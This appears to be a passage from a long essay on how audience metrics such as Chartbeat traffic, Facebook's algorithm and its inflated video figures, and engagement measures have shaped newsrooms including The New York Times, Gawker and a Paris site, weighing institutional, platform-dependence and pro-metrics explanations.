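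## The view that institutions decide what metrics mean

Gawker and *The New York Times* were both Chartbeat clients, but traffic dominated the working day at Gawker and seldom came up at the *Times*. Sociologists who emphasize this contrast argue that an audience metric's effect on a newsroom depends on who has to answer for the number and what people there believe it measures. In their view, an institution's history and chain of command determine how far a metric can displace its mission.

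### One dashboard in New York and Paris

Angèle Christin's *Metrics at Work* (2020) makes the fullest case for this view. Christin did four years of fieldwork in web newsrooms in New York and Paris and conducted more than 100 interviews. The research covered eight newsrooms and over 500 hours of observation, according to Christin and Petre, but the book concentrates on two news sites, which she calls The Notebook (in New York) and LaPlace (in Paris). They had similar editorial goals and even similar office furniture, and both used Chartbeat software. In a review of the book, also titled *Metrics at work*, Møller Hartley (2020) adds that financial trouble in online journalism from 2008 onward led both newsrooms to judge their work increasingly by clicks.

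Stanford News' *What this Stanford scholar learned about clickbait will surprise you* (2018) reports that Christin found clicks mattered more to writers in Paris than in New York. One would expect the reverse, because the French state heavily subsidizes the news media. Her article on the two sites, *Counting Clicks* (2018), reports that editors in New York made significant decisions based on metrics, while staff writers there were relatively unconcerned. In Paris, editors had mixed feelings about metrics, while staff writers fixated on them.

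A New York editor told Christin that the site's data showed "the more we publish, the more readers we get." A Paris editor claimed not to follow Chartbeat much, because watching it all the time led to choices that might be bad for the publication's identity. Yet according to The Society Pages' summary of the research, some Paris writers said a high or low count affected their mood at work or their reporting decisions.

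### What a click stood for

Christin traces the difference to how journalists in each country have historically thought about their readers. Zilberstein explains in *What Does A 'Click' Count For?* that American journalism became a profession early and rejected audience data as it did so. The business department handled circulation, and journalists worked as a small circle at some distance from their readers. French journalists saw themselves as intellectuals who took part in political debate and had a duty to educate the public. They also complained about circulation as a market pressure, but a large readership showed that they mattered in public life.

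Writers on the web kept these habits. In Zilberstein's example, a New York journalist may see 10,000 clicks as a market success that has no bearing on the article's quality, while a Paris journalist may see them as evidence of having informed the public about something relevant. The New York journalist can therefore dismiss a low number as someone else's responsibility, but the Paris journalist can't easily do so, because clicks seem to measure something French journalists consider part of their job.

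A strong sense of mission does not necessarily protect people from a metric. The Paris writers' sense of mission left them more open to value capture, while the New York writers were safer partly because they thought clicks were only about money.

The two sites also divided authority differently. Stiglich (2021) describes The Notebook as having separate roles for managers, editors and journalists, centralized authority and clear rules. Editors felt responsible for the site's commercial success, so writers could leave it to them. LaPlace had a looser hierarchy, and journalists had to work out mostly on their own what counted as a good performance. Chartbeat provided a measure that updated every few seconds. Christin calls The Notebook's arrangement bureaucratic power and LaPlace's disciplinary power, the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for control through getting people to monitor themselves.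 Petre saw something similar at Gawker, where writers felt that the pressure came from within.

### How well the explanation holds up

Comparing The Notebook with LaPlace can't separate these causes, because the two newsrooms differed in both country and chain of command. Gawker was also in New York, so its writers shared the national tradition of The Notebook's writers, but they watched the dial constantly because their pay and jobs depended on traffic. National tradition is therefore not enough to keep writers indifferent to metrics. *When it comes to chasing clicks, journalists say one thing* (Christin, 2014) had already listed country as one of several influences, along with a site's size, age and finances, its management style, and whether its staff had come from print.

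LaPlace's finances suggest a rival explanation. Its writers had a good reason to watch Chartbeat, regardless of the history of the French press, because their new owner was demanding more readers. The site started in 2007 as an independent publication, but a larger media group bought it in 2011, the year Christin's fieldwork began, and repeatedly asked for more traffic. In December 2012 the founders, who still ran the site, sent the staff an email titled "the battle for the audience." They wrote that a larger audience was vital in the commercial crisis facing all the media. A second email announced individual meetings about goals and a monthly report to each writer on articles published and visitor numbers.

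However, the staff's reply is hard to explain by fear alone. They wrote that they wanted to take part in the battle and had proposals for raising traffic. But they refused numerical goals for their output, asked management not to send individual figures and said that being evaluated on clicks reflected "a loss of identity." Writers in this newsroom followed their clicks closely as a sign of their standing with readers, yet the staff rejected clicks as a management target. This is good evidence for Christin's main claim that one number can have two meanings. Christin and Petre call the managers' mistake overspelling, which means making the link between a metric and money too explicit.

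The New York writers Christin found unconcerned may also have cared more than they said. In her 2014 article, she reports that many writers across the sites she studied said they did not care about page views but almost always checked whether they were on the list of the ten most-read articles. Checking the list is a much weaker response to metrics than choosing subjects by it. Some writers resisted pressure from their editors by, for example, writing one clickbait piece for every five articles to "reset the scale," though this still meant writing a fifth of their articles for traffic.

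### Restricted numbers at *The New York Times*

Petre studied the *Times* between 2011 and 2015 through 23 interviews with 20 reporters, columnists, editors, bloggers and analysts. She could not observe the newsroom, so her account of how people used metrics relies on what they told her.

As a rule, editors could see traffic figures and reporters could not. The newsroom had no screens showing traffic, although even *The Washington Post* had them by then. Editors with access decided for themselves whether to consult the figures, which had little influence on editorial decisions outside blogs and interactive features. The executive editor, Bill Keller, had said in 2010 that readers came to the paper for its judgment rather than the crowd's.

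Some staff feared that reporters who saw the figures would start to choose frivolous subjects. Petre thinks editors worried more about reporters misreading the figures. One interviewee did not know whether the difference between 425,000 hits and 372,000 meant anything. An editor complained that reporters whose stories topped the public list of most-emailed articles would ask for a place on the home page. This complaint was also about authority, because an independent measure of success would let reporters challenge an editor's view of what was newsworthy. The restriction protected both the paper's judgment and the editors' power, and it is hard to say which mattered more to them.

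Editors did show reporters figures when it suited them. One told Petre, "If I need to prove a point, I go there." Another called a reporter in to see how well her series on the war in Afghanistan had done. A third was sending three reporters to a World Series game, and the one assigned to the baseball blog was unhappy because the other two would be writing for print. The editor asked an analyst for traffic data to show that the blog would have the larger audience.

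Editors at the *Times* mostly used metrics to support decisions they had already made. This kept metrics from determining editorial decisions, but it wasn't controlled use. An editor who looks at the figures only to prove a point is unlikely to learn that readers gave up on an important story because it was badly explained. One reporter wanted to know at which paragraph people stopped reading but had no way to find out.

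Reporters at the *Times* still cared about metrics and found ways around the rules that limited their access. Some used free tools to follow the response to their stories on social media, and a few still had access from earlier jobs at the paper. One looked over the shoulder of a web producer, a junior employee who had a Chartbeat account.

The *Times* also had an important metric of its own: annual reviews counted how many of a reporter's stories had appeared on page one. An editor who had once been an exclusively digital reporter recalled that this was the only figure in her review. After a first page-one story, a reporter received an aluminum plate etched with the page. Editors decided which stories ran there. Traffic may have mattered so little partly because the newsroom already had a number that affected careers.

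Petre attributes the paper's resistance to its 164-year history, its prestige and the single family that held majority ownership, which together had long shielded the newsroom from commercial pressure. Several interviewees couldn't imagine the *Times* making decisions purely by metrics. "There's no danger of that at The Times," one reporter said. But not everyone at the paper was shielded. The interactive features group weighed expected traffic against the hours of work required, and built its most elaborate projects only if it expected a large audience. Traffic was also a major consideration in decisions to create, expand or cut blogs.

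Christin found a similar division within newsrooms. Stiglich reports that journalists in less "serious" sections or without standard employment contracts constantly relied on metrics to prove their worth, while those with prestigious subjects and secure jobs were more likely to dismiss the numbers as commercial. Both cases suggest that institutions protect the people with the most status first. A researcher who interviewed only senior political reporters would probably overestimate how well that protection worked.

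The comparison with Gawker is also imperfect because the two newsrooms did not have quite the same tool. The *Times* had used the most basic version of Chartbeat's dashboard and had only recently upgraded to the fuller one that Gawker and most other large newsrooms had. However, the *Times* had chosen to wait that long to upgrade.

### How the paper's practice has changed

The restrictions were already loosening when Petre published her report in May 2015. An internal team studying the paper's digital problems had persuaded the new executive editor, Dean Baquet, to make more use of metrics, partly by pointing out that many reporters were finding the figures on their own. In the fall of 2014 the paper set up a 23-person audience development team in the newsroom. The following February, Baquet told departments to stop competing for page one and to compete instead for "Dean's list," a selection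 of stories that would get the best display on digital platforms, though senior editors still chose them.

In September 2015 the *Times* opened Stela, a dashboard it had built itself, to the whole newsroom. Reporters had previously needed an analyst to get most of the figures it showed. Nieman Lab's *The New York Times is trying to narrow the distance* (2016) reports that use was "tepid" in the first month or two but had reached 1,300 people a month by the following summer. That was about the size of the news staff, although some users worked in marketing and product development.

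Stela's developers had learned from old worries about misreading metrics. People in training sessions often asked whether a number was good, and the developers wanted to help them answer without giving each story a single score. They pointed out, for example, that readers spend more time on longer articles, so a high figure for time spent might mean little. This looks much more like controlled use than the previous arrangement.

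But Stela also brought metrics into the choice of subjects, though most of Petre's interviewees had wanted to keep them out. By 2016 the paper's lead growth editor was excited that the tool could help develop story ideas. For instance, editors might follow up on a story because it had drawn many comments.

In January 2017, seven *New York Times* journalists set out a strategy for the newsroom in *Journalism That Stands Apart*. They called the paper "a subscription-first business" and wrote that it was not trying to win "a pageviews arms race." They also objected to the resources that went into stories few people read, and saw "little justification" for these except in "mission-driven areas" or where there was evidence of special value to subscribers. They wrote that the least-read stories were often "dutiful" ones that added little to what readers could find free elsewhere.

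The exception for mission-driven areas is important because it lets the newsroom put its mission ahead of the metric. Still, by 2017 editors had to justify a story that few people read, which they hadn't needed to do under Keller.

Editors have since given software some control over the home page. beSpacific's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* quotes the Times explaining that it published over 250 stories a day and had room on the home page for only 50 to 60. Nieman Lab reported in 2024 that, for some parts of the page, editors either pick a pool of eligible stories or set the rules for selecting one. An algorithm that learns from readers' behavior then often sets the order. The aim is "to elevate human curation, not to replace it," according to American Press Institute's *The New York Times lays out how editorially-driven algorithms influence its homepage*.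 Editors still control the pool and the rules, but popularity now affects how prominently these stories appear, which one of Petre's interviewees had opposed.

### Weak metrics or different routes

This variation doesn't show that metrics have little influence of their own. At The Notebook, metrics affected the work through editors, who acted on the figures whether or not the writers cared. At LaPlace, they affected it through writers, even though editors had doubts. Christin reported in a 2014 article that real-time figures had become central to daily routines at every site she studied. Her two newsrooms differed in who felt the pressure and how they understood it, but both had moved toward judging their work by clicks.

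It is less clear whether the two sites' journalism also differed. Møller Hartley writes that the book leaves readers asking how the different interpretations of metrics produce different journalistic content. If The Notebook and LaPlace published much the same mixture of stories, their staffs merely felt differently about doing the same thing. Showing that an institution can remove a metric's influence would require a newsroom that depended on clicks for income as much as its rivals did and still chose different stories. The *Times* is the closest case here, but it had more income from subscribers than most.

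The research rules out a simple version of the pessimistic view, in which a dashboard has the same effect everywhere. It also helps in choosing remedies, because one that works in one newsroom may fail in another. Hiding the dashboard from The Notebook's writers would have achieved little, because it was their editors who acted on it. At LaPlace, hiding it might have helped, at least until the owner began asking for traffic.

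The claim that institutions decide what metrics mean is too strong, because managers can favor one meaning but can't simply impose it. Christin (2015), in *Web analytics in the workplace*, distinguishes three meanings of clicks: information about the audience, a measure of employees' performance, and a sign of a journalist's reputation. She argues that web metrics spread so widely because they were vague enough for everybody to project their own interests onto them. In an email, LaPlace's founders tried to present traffic as a shared battle for the site's independence, but their staff read the email as an attack on the site's identity.

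Christin and Petre describe gentler methods that worked better elsewhere, such as praising serious stories that also drew large audiences or building an in-house dashboard to suit the publication. They call this making peace with metrics. Their evidence shows that journalists came to accept the numbers, but not that the numbers did no harm. Staff may stop objecting because the newsroom has brought a metric under control, or because they no longer notice what it has changed.

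### When income falls

In 2014 Christin found that journalists at publications with high editorial ambitions and unstable finances were particularly likely to be conflicted about metrics. LaPlace was such a publication, and its culture did not protect it for long. Most of the staff left after the dispute over traffic. The site went from 15 full-time journalists in 2014 to four in 2018, and it eventually became a section of its parent company's website.

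The *Times* faced no comparable test in the years when Petre was interviewing there. It began charging for digital access in 2011, and by 2014, according to its own report, *The Full New York Times Innovation Report*, the paywall had brought financial stability and the newsroom was much less anxious than it had been a few years earlier. Digital-only subscriptions rose from none to more than 1.5 million in under six years. Nieman Lab's *Readers reign supreme, and other takeaways from The New York Times* (2020) reports that the company passed $800 million in annual digital revenue in 2019, a year ahead of its target. The family may well have protected the newsroom, but it did so while a new source of income was growing.

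The pandemic was a harder test. Advertising revenue fell 43.9 percent in the second quarter of 2020, but by then the paper had 5.7 million digital subscriptions, according to Nieman Lab. Print advertising in the fourth quarter was still 37.9 percent lower than a year earlier, yet Poynter (2021) found that total revenue and operating profit had held steady. The *Times* got through the collapse in advertising because its readers were paying. A family-owned paper without those subscribers would have had to rely on the family's willingness to accept losses, and the *Times* case doesn't show how long the family would have done so.

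The timing of the changes at the *Times* supports the institutional view in one respect. The newspaper gave reporters access to metrics after its finances had steadied, following an internal campaign that won over the executive editor. If financial desperation alone had brought metrics into newsrooms, the *Times* would probably have done so earlier. But money still mattered. In 2015 the company set out to double its digital revenue within five years, and according to the 2017 strategy, the digital business was not yet large enough to support the newsroom's ambitions. Ambitious growth targets can push an institution toward a metric even when it isn't in financial trouble.

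A newsroom can also come to treat subscriptions as its goal. The 2017 strategy argued that they were a better guide than page views because people would pay only for excellent journalism, so "our incentives point us toward journalistic excellence." As long as that remains true, it is hard to tell whether the *Times* is pursuing its mission or subscriptions. The difference would be clearer if important reporting began to drive subscribers away and editors had to decide whether to continue it.

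## The view that dependence on platforms explains the change

A third account of what happened in newsrooms gives less weight to dashboards and newsroom culture than to who controls a publisher's readers and income. If Facebook sends a website a third of its visitors and then starts to favor video, the website will make video even if its editors object. *The New York Times* earned enough from subscriptions to decide for itself how much traffic mattered, but few other publishers did.

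### Resource dependence and growing alike

Organizational theorists call the underlying idea resource dependence. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, who developed it in the 1970s, argued that an organization has to satisfy whoever supplies what it can't do without, and that suppliers have more power when they are hard to replace. Law schools depended on their applicants in much this way, and applicants used the *U.S. News* ranking. A dependent organization can follow a metric without anyone there confusing it with the mission, because people can see what will happen if they ignore it.

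In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that the more one organization depends on another, the more similar to it it will become. They called this process isomorphism. In *Isomorphism through algorithms* (2018), Caplan and boyd apply the idea to Facebook's News Feed algorithm, the software that decides which posts each user sees. They compare it to a government bureaucracy, which makes everyone who deals with it fill in the same forms. Some of the pressure on publishers was direct, because posts that didn't suit the algorithm reached few people. Publishers also copied one another, because Facebook changed its rules often and explained little, so the safest course was to imitate publishers that were doing well.

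In 2013 Facebook's algorithm favored posts with many likes and comments, and BuzzFeed reported that its visits from Facebook had grown by 855 percent. Upworthy, a site known for emotional headlines, also did well. Then Facebook began to penalize clickbait and to consider how long people spent reading an article. Upworthy lost 46 percent of its visits from Facebook in two months. Its co-founder, Eli Pariser, responded by changing how the company measured its success, and said it was moving toward Facebook's focus on "engaged time."

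*The Platform Press* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2017), a study of technology companies and American journalism, states the view in its strongest form. It says platforms had come to control what audiences saw, who was paid for their attention, and even which formats and types of journalism flourished. Caplan and boyd are more cautious, noting that some news organizations responded to Facebook's changes much less than others and leaving the reasons to later research.

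### The pivot to video

In June 2014 Facebook announced that it would show more video to people who seemed to like it. Most large American news organizations then posted more video directly to Facebook, although newspapers were slower than broadcasters and online publishers. Facebook opened its live video service to ordinary users in December 2015. It also paid news organizations and others millions of dollars to produce a daily or weekly quota of live videos, according to Nieman Lab's *Happy birthday, Facebook! These are the 10 most important moments* (2019). A publisher with such a contract had a reason to make live video even if nobody on its staff thought it was worthwhile.

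In June 2016 Nicola Mendelsohn, a Facebook executive, said that the platform would probably be "all video" within five years. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, spoke of a "new golden age of video" that year, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Facebook's bogus video claims just cost it $40 million*.

Publishers began to replace writers with video producers. The Signal's *A golden age of video journalism* lists some of the cuts: Upworthy laid off 14 people in 2016 to focus on video, Mashable laid off about 30 later that year, and Vice laid off about 60 in July 2017. Quartz also reports that MTV News moved from long written pieces to short videos, and that Vocativ dismissed its whole newsroom to switch to video.

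The videos often found an audience but earned little. On January 11, 2018, Facebook announced that users would see more posts from friends and family and fewer from publishers. Less than six weeks later, the online publisher Vox Media laid off about 50 people, or 5 percent of its workforce, many of whom made video for social platforms. Its chief executive, Jim Bankoff, told staff in a memo quoted by Nieman Lab that the company's social video was "surpassing their audience growth goals" but would not be a viable source of audience or revenue growth compared with other investments.

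Vox Media cut a department that was beating its targets because it no longer expected the numbers to lead to anything. This fits the dependence view well, since a company that had come to value audience growth for its own sake would probably have kept the department. However, Bankoff was responsible for revenue, and the people who made the videos may have believed in them more than he did.

### Facebook's faulty average

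For much of this period Facebook also overstated how long people watched videos. It told advertisers that the "average duration of video viewed" was the total time people spent watching a video divided by the number of people who had played it. But from May 2014 to September 2016, Facebook divided by only the plays that lasted at least three seconds, while still counting the seconds from shorter plays in the total.

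The advertisers who sued Facebook illustrated the error with four people who watch a video for 1, 2, 4 and 9 seconds:

- Correct average: (1 + 2 + 4 + 9) ÷ 4 = 4 seconds
- Facebook's average: (1 + 2 + 4 + 9) ÷ 2 = 8 seconds

The faulty average could also rise when the true average fell. If a fifth person scrolls past after one second, the true average falls to 17 ÷ 5, or 3.4 seconds, but Facebook's rises to 17 ÷ 2, or 8.5. Videos on Facebook started automatically as people scrolled, so very short plays were common. A publisher comparing two videos by this figure might have preferred the one that more people had scrolled past.

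The size of the error depended only on how many people left early, because Facebook's average exceeded the true one by a factor of

all plays ÷ plays of three seconds or more

An overstatement of 60 to 80 percent therefore means that roughly 40 percent of plays ended within three seconds, while one of 150 to 900 percent would mean that 60 to 90 percent did.

The two ranges given in accounts of the affair have different origins. In September 2016 Facebook admitted the miscalculation in a public statement but gave no percentage. The lower range comes from a memo in which Publicis Media, an advertising agency, described what Facebook had told it, according to Fortune (2016), citing *The Wall Street Journal*. Facebook said the error had not affected advertisers' bills or its other video figures, such as the number of views. The mistake therefore did not mislead publishers who had mainly followed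 view counts, though Facebook counted three seconds as a view.

The higher range is an allegation from the advertisers' *Fourth Amended Class Action Complaint* (2018), which cites an internal Facebook summary of a case in which the average had risen from 2.0 seconds to 17.5. The complaint also quotes a Facebook engineer who described the mismatch in July 2015, more than a year before the company announced it. Meyer's *Facebook Admitted That It Was Inflating Video Metrics* (2018) reports that Facebook called it "false" to suggest that it had tried to hide the problem.

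In October 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $40 million to settle the case while maintaining that the suit was "without merit," according to Fortune (2019). The advertisers had thought they might win as much as $200 million at trial but considered the outcome too uncertain. The settlement did not establish the size of the error, and it gave nothing to the publishers who had invested in video or to the journalists they had laid off.

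### Did the error cause the layoffs?

Publishers received the inflated figures, and Jackson quotes *The Wall Street Journal* as reporting that many media companies used such data to help decide what to post. Digiday's *Facebook's metrics blunder causes publishers to fret, too* reports the reaction of Mark Frankel, the head of social media at BBC News, after Facebook disclosed several more errors. He said that budgets and the way teams were deployed could change if the BBC lost confidence in Facebook's measures of success. In Nieman Lab, the journalist Laura Hazard Owen argued that publishers had trusted Facebook's data over their own and believed it showed a huge audience for news video.

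That doesn't establish how many layoffs, if any, the error caused. In a passage quoted by Awful Announcing, Owen acknowledged that outsiders could not see what publishers' own analytics had shown. Nor could anyone separate the pivot's damage from the financial trouble that had made publishers desperate enough to try it.

The dates also suggest that deception alone does not explain the change. Vice made its cuts in July 2017, ten months after Facebook publicly admitted the error. Its managers could have known that the average was wrong, although plans made earlier may have been hard to abandon. Facebook was still enthusiastic about video and still had power over who saw it. Dependence therefore explains at least the later layoffs better than the faulty number does.

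### What happens when the reward changes

On the dependence view, a newsroom should change course as soon as the platform changes what it rewards, whereas on the value-capture view, people who have come to believe in the metric should keep pursuing it for some time afterward.

Shen's *Platforms as Editors* (2025) tests this view unusually directly. It matched the print and online headlines of the same articles at eleven major American newspapers and scored their political slant by comparing their phrases with those that Democrats and Republicans used in Congress. Online headlines were more slanted on average. Shen then compared the three weeks before and the three weeks after July 19, 2022, when Facebook announced that it had changed its algorithm to reduce political content in users' feeds.

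Average views per post fell by about 27 percent. Outlets posted as often as before, but their online wording moved back toward that of print, especially on political stories. Before the announcement, each extra point of slant in a print headline was associated with an extra 0.71 points of difference between the print and online versions, compared with 0.41 afterward. The emotional tone of the headlines did not change, which suggests that editors were responding to the announcement about politics rather than rewriting headlines in general.

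The print headlines make this good evidence for dependence. Editors had a print version of each headline all along, and they departed from it less once doing so brought fewer readers. If they had come to believe that the slanted version was better journalism, it would be odd for them to change their minds within three weeks.

But Shen's measure of slant is crude. It gave a strongly liberal score to the *Times* headline "Republicans' 4-Step Plan to Repeal the Affordable Care Act" and a neutral score to the print version, with the phrase "Dismantling the Care Act," though many readers would find the print wording harsher. The effect was also smaller over four weeks than over three. Shen estimates that changes to the algorithm could remove about 90 percent of the added slant, but that figure comes from a model in which newspapers choose their slant to gain views and engagement, so it can't show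 that this was their motive.

A platform's rewards can also bring a newsroom closer to its mission. In December 2013 and August 2014, Facebook changed its algorithm to favor higher-quality news. *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook* (Garz and Szucs, 2023) uses German newspapers' print editions as a comparison and finds that the changes led the papers to post about 30 percent more substantive political news on Facebook. Newspapers that did this were following Facebook as much as those that hired video teams.

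### Slower and uneven responses

Headlines are easy to change, but larger changes took longer, and some publishers made hardly any. *The institutional impacts of algorithmic distribution* (Bailo, Meese and Hurcombe, 2021) followed 32 Australian news outlets on Facebook from 2014 to 2020. After Facebook's January 2018 algorithm change, the women's site Mamamia spent two years adjusting its posting, then cut it considerably in 2020. The *Herald Sun*, a Melbourne newspaper, posted less in 2018 but more in 2019, while *The Guardian* did not change its output dramatically at the time.

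Outlets also differed in how much they depended on Facebook. Around the 2018 change, Facebook's share of visits to social news sites, which wrote mainly for social media, fell from almost 40 percent to 20 percent. Newspapers and public broadcasters had received only about 10 percent of their visits from Facebook before the change. In February 2021, Facebook blocked news in Australia for a week in a dispute over paying publishers. Traffic to Australian news sites fell by about 13 percent within the country and 30 percent from overseas. Most publishers could survive losing that many readers, though it would hurt them.

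These figures support a modest form of the dependence view, in which a platform's influence varies with how much a publisher stands to lose. Consistent with this, most publishers in a Reuters Institute study made only limited use of the formats that kept readers on a platform, partly because those formats brought in too little money. The institute also found that the effects of the 2018 change varied but were mostly far from the disaster some commentators had predicted.

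Australia's public broadcasters fit the theory less well. The ABC and SBS relied little on Facebook for traffic and were mostly noncommercial, yet their posts drew more reactions, comments and shares after 2018, while engagement with most other outlets' posts fell. Bailo and colleagues suggest that Facebook may have favored sources that people trusted. They also point out that public broadcasters have a duty to reach as many citizens as possible, which gave them a reason unrelated to advertising to engage with social media. Institutions may therefore follow a platform to reach the audience their mission requires, as well as to earn income.

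A quick change of course doesn't rule out value capture either. A publisher could pursue shares one year, reading time the next and video after that without asking whether it should be trying to reach the most people on Facebook. Upworthy went further than dependence required. It could have adapted to Facebook and kept its own measure of success, but Pariser changed the measure too. A better test is what a publisher does when the platform stops rewarding news altogether. Some Australian publishers responded by working harder on their Google results, which suggests that they still wanted traffic and had only changed where they sought it. *Facebook, news media and platform dependency* (2021), which draws on interviews, also reports that Australian news organizations were diversifying the ways they distributed their work.

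The opposite mistake is to conclude that a newsroom's values have changed because its earlier work doesn't come back, when the cause may be lasting damage. A newsroom that laid off its writers to make video may not return to writing after the reward for video disappears, even if everyone there wants to, because the writers have found other jobs and the money has gone.

### Search, social media and AI answers

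Since then, Facebook has again changed how much it rewards news. Reactions to news organizations' posts fell by 78 percent between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to other pages rose, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025). Reactions to news posts rose again in early 2025, after Facebook's parent company, Meta, ended its policy of demoting news and politics. Publishers who depended on Facebook should have welcomed the change and posted more, but those who remembered 2018 had good reason to hesitate before hiring anyone in response.

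Search engines reward publishers for covering what people are already searching for. Newsrooms have hired specialists to write headlines for search and follow rising topics. Shen notes that in 2023 the *Times* advertised for an editor who would keep the paper visible in searches on the day's biggest stories and plan for events that people were expected to search for. Search therefore has some influence on which stories newsrooms choose and when they run them, as well as how they word them.

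AI answer services, such as ChatGPT and the summaries that Google places above many search results, often give readers the substance of an article without sending them to the site that published it. The publisher may get a link, which a satisfied reader has little reason to follow, or a licensing fee. Publishers have responded with both lawsuits and contracts. The *Times* sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2023 and agreed in 2025 to license its journalism to Amazon for use in AI.

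The license fees AI companies pay need not depend on how many people read a particular story. If dependence on platforms is the main cause of the change, newsrooms that earn a lot from licensing should gradually care less about clicks and more about whatever AI companies will pay for, such as a steady supply of reliable new facts. If newsrooms kept judging stories by clicks after clicks stopped bringing in revenue, that would be much better evidence of value capture than anything in the pivot to video.

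## The view that audience metrics correct an institution's goals

Defenders of metrics question an assumption behind the three accounts so far, that a newsroom's original goals were worth protecting. Newspapers and broadcasters said they served the public, but before the internet their staff knew little about who was reading or watching. A newsroom that changes its goals after seeing audience figures may therefore be correcting an old mistake.

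### What journalists knew about their audience

The best evidence for this view predates audience dashboards by decades. In *Deciding What's News*, the sociologist Herbert Gans (1979) reported on fieldwork at CBS Evening News, NBC Nightly News, *Newsweek* and *Time*. He had expected journalists at commercial companies to think about the audience when they chose stories, and was surprised to find that they knew little about it and rejected most of its feedback. One top editor said, "I basically edit for my wife." The journalists worked for their superiors and themselves, and assumed that what bored them would bore everyone else.

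Television journalists imagined their viewers as basically middle-class, and some could not understand why so many commercials were for denture adhesives and laxatives. But about half of the two programs' adult viewers in 1974 were 55 or older, and their median household income was about $3,000 below the national median of $13,000. Gans met only one television journalist who knew that the audience was mainly working-class. The newsmagazines sometimes tried to discourage poorer and less educated readers, for example by leaving out explanations they might need. Advertisers preferred affluent readers, so the business departments had no reason to object.

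Journalists had some good reasons to distrust feedback. People who wrote letters were not typical of the audience, and Gans judged 18 percent of NBC's letters in one month to be partly or wholly incomprehensible. Audience researchers reported to executives, who might use their findings to demand more sensational news. But journalists also feared losing control over what counted as news. When network researchers showed journalists how a sample of viewers had rated news films, the journalists were appalled that viewers liked the films journalists thought were poor and disliked the ones they thought were good. The journalists did not notice that viewers were judging the subjects rather than the filmmaking, and preferred subjects that affected their own lives.

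The journalists could have learned from this without lowering their standards. Gans observed that national news rarely explained how a new presidential policy would affect people on high and low incomes, and a newsroom could have added that explanation to its most serious stories. Instead, by 1978 NBC's researchers had gained the journalists' trust partly by no longer making recommendations or running studies meant to cast doubt on their news judgment.

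However, a newsroom that followed its audience during Watergate might have served the public worse. *Newsweek*'s mail ran 10 to 1 against its coverage of the scandal. But several Watergate covers were among the newsmagazines' best sellers at newsstands, so an editor who wanted to follow the audience would first have had to choose between mail and sales as the measure.

### Readers' choices as votes

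Defenders of metrics make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that readers' choices deserve weight in deciding what matters. The second is that good metrics, such as reading time, return visits and subscriptions, reward good work. An editor could accept only the first and publish gossip because readers want it, or accept only the second and think readers should have no say in what matters.

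Advocates of data-driven decisions argue that metrics create a more democratic system "where readers matter more than editors," according to Columbia Journalism Review's *When metrics drive newsroom culture* (2015). Jack Riley, who led audience development at the *Huffington Post* in Britain, made a related argument in the Reuters Institute's *Editorial Analytics*, a study based on more than 30 interviews. He said that if journalists are proud of a piece but no one reads it, it has no impact at all.

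Riley's argument is strong when applied to articles that nobody reads, since they can't serve a newsroom's mission to inform the public. It is weaker when applied to articles with few readers. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Audience in the Mind's Eye* (2019) points out that journalists often want to reach the right people, such as policymakers, rather than as many as possible. For example, a report on a dangerous bridge may need to reach only one person in the highways department.

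Traffic is also less like an election than the word "democratic" suggests. Page views count someone who visits 40 times as 40 people and leave out people who have given up on the news. Whoever pays for the measurement influences whose choices it includes. In the 1970s, the main television audience reports put everyone over 55 into a single group because sponsors weren't interested in older people, although they made up about half of the evening news audience. Subscription numbers also favor people who can afford to subscribe.

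Readers can choose only from what editors offer. In August 2013, CNN put a story about the singer Miley Cyrus's performance at an awards show at the top of its website, and it drew more traffic than any other story that day. Petre recounts that the satirical site *The Onion* responded with a fake column in which CNN's digital editor explained that the placement was meant to get clicks. The traffic reflected both readers' interest and the editors' decision to put Cyrus in the top spot.

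Even a freely chosen click records only what someone did at that moment. The same person may click on the Cyrus story over lunch and, on reflection, want the site to lead with the war in Syria. A commentary in European Business Review contrasts editors' confidence that their data show what people want with a survey in which many Britons said they tried to avoid Brexit news. People may also claim more serious tastes in surveys than they have. But if readers deserve a say because their judgment matters, editors need to know what readers would endorse after some thought, and clicks are poor evidence of that.

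The Irish Times (2024) similarly distinguishes journalism that interests the public from journalism in the public interest. It reports that most editorial staff accept that the two often differ, but disagree about how far to use the first to attract readers to the second.

### Whether good metrics reward good work

The second claim could avoid this problem, because people may think harder about finishing a long article or paying for a subscription than about clicking on a headline. Rosenstiel argues in *Solving journalism's hidden problem* that page views cannot show whether readers valued a story or felt it had wasted their time. At the American Press Institute, he developed an alternative with 55 publications, whose editors tagged each story by topic, type and other features.

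Major enterprise stories, ambitious reporting that a newsroom does on its own initiative, scored 48 percent higher than other stories on an overall measure of engagement but made up only 1 percent of what the publications produced. Long stories, averaging 1,200 words, scored 23 percent higher. Crime was among the most engaging topics, but brief police items did badly online.

These findings count against the assumption that readers want only short, frivolous stories. But they don't show that a newsroom would get the same results by doubling its enterprise reporting. Editors probably give these stories to their best reporters, pick the most promising subjects and promote them heavily. Long articles also take longer to read, although that can't by itself explain why they drew 11 percent more page views.

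Comparing stories by score also ignores the time each one takes. Suppose an ordinary story takes a day and scores 100, while an enterprise story takes a five-day week and scores 148. The enterprise story scores higher, but a reporter who writes five ordinary stories in the same week scores 500, more than three times as much. Work that scores highest per story can therefore score lowest per hour, the measure used in Gawker's pay rule.

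Some of the people who make the second claim sell or promote analytics. The American Press Institute offered its system to publishers and promoted it in Poynter (2016) as "a clear, evidence-based roadmap" for increasing traffic. In a review of Petre's book, the analytics company smartocto complained that she had described an early phase, and said that by 2022 many newsrooms were using reading time, loyalty and conversions (visits that lead to a subscription or another desired action). That is probably true of its customers, but writers at Gawker still watched the dial even though better measures were available.

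In their Reuters Institute study, Federica Cherubini and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen give more weight to how a newsroom uses its metrics. They use the term "editorial analytics" for data that a newsroom fits to its own priorities, uses for both daily decisions and long-term planning, and keeps revising. *The Guardian*'s audience editor, Chris Moran, described the newspaper as "data-informed not data-led." De Correspondent, a Dutch site without advertising, paid most attention to the number of new members. Its publisher said the site used data to validate its own ideas "but never the other way around."

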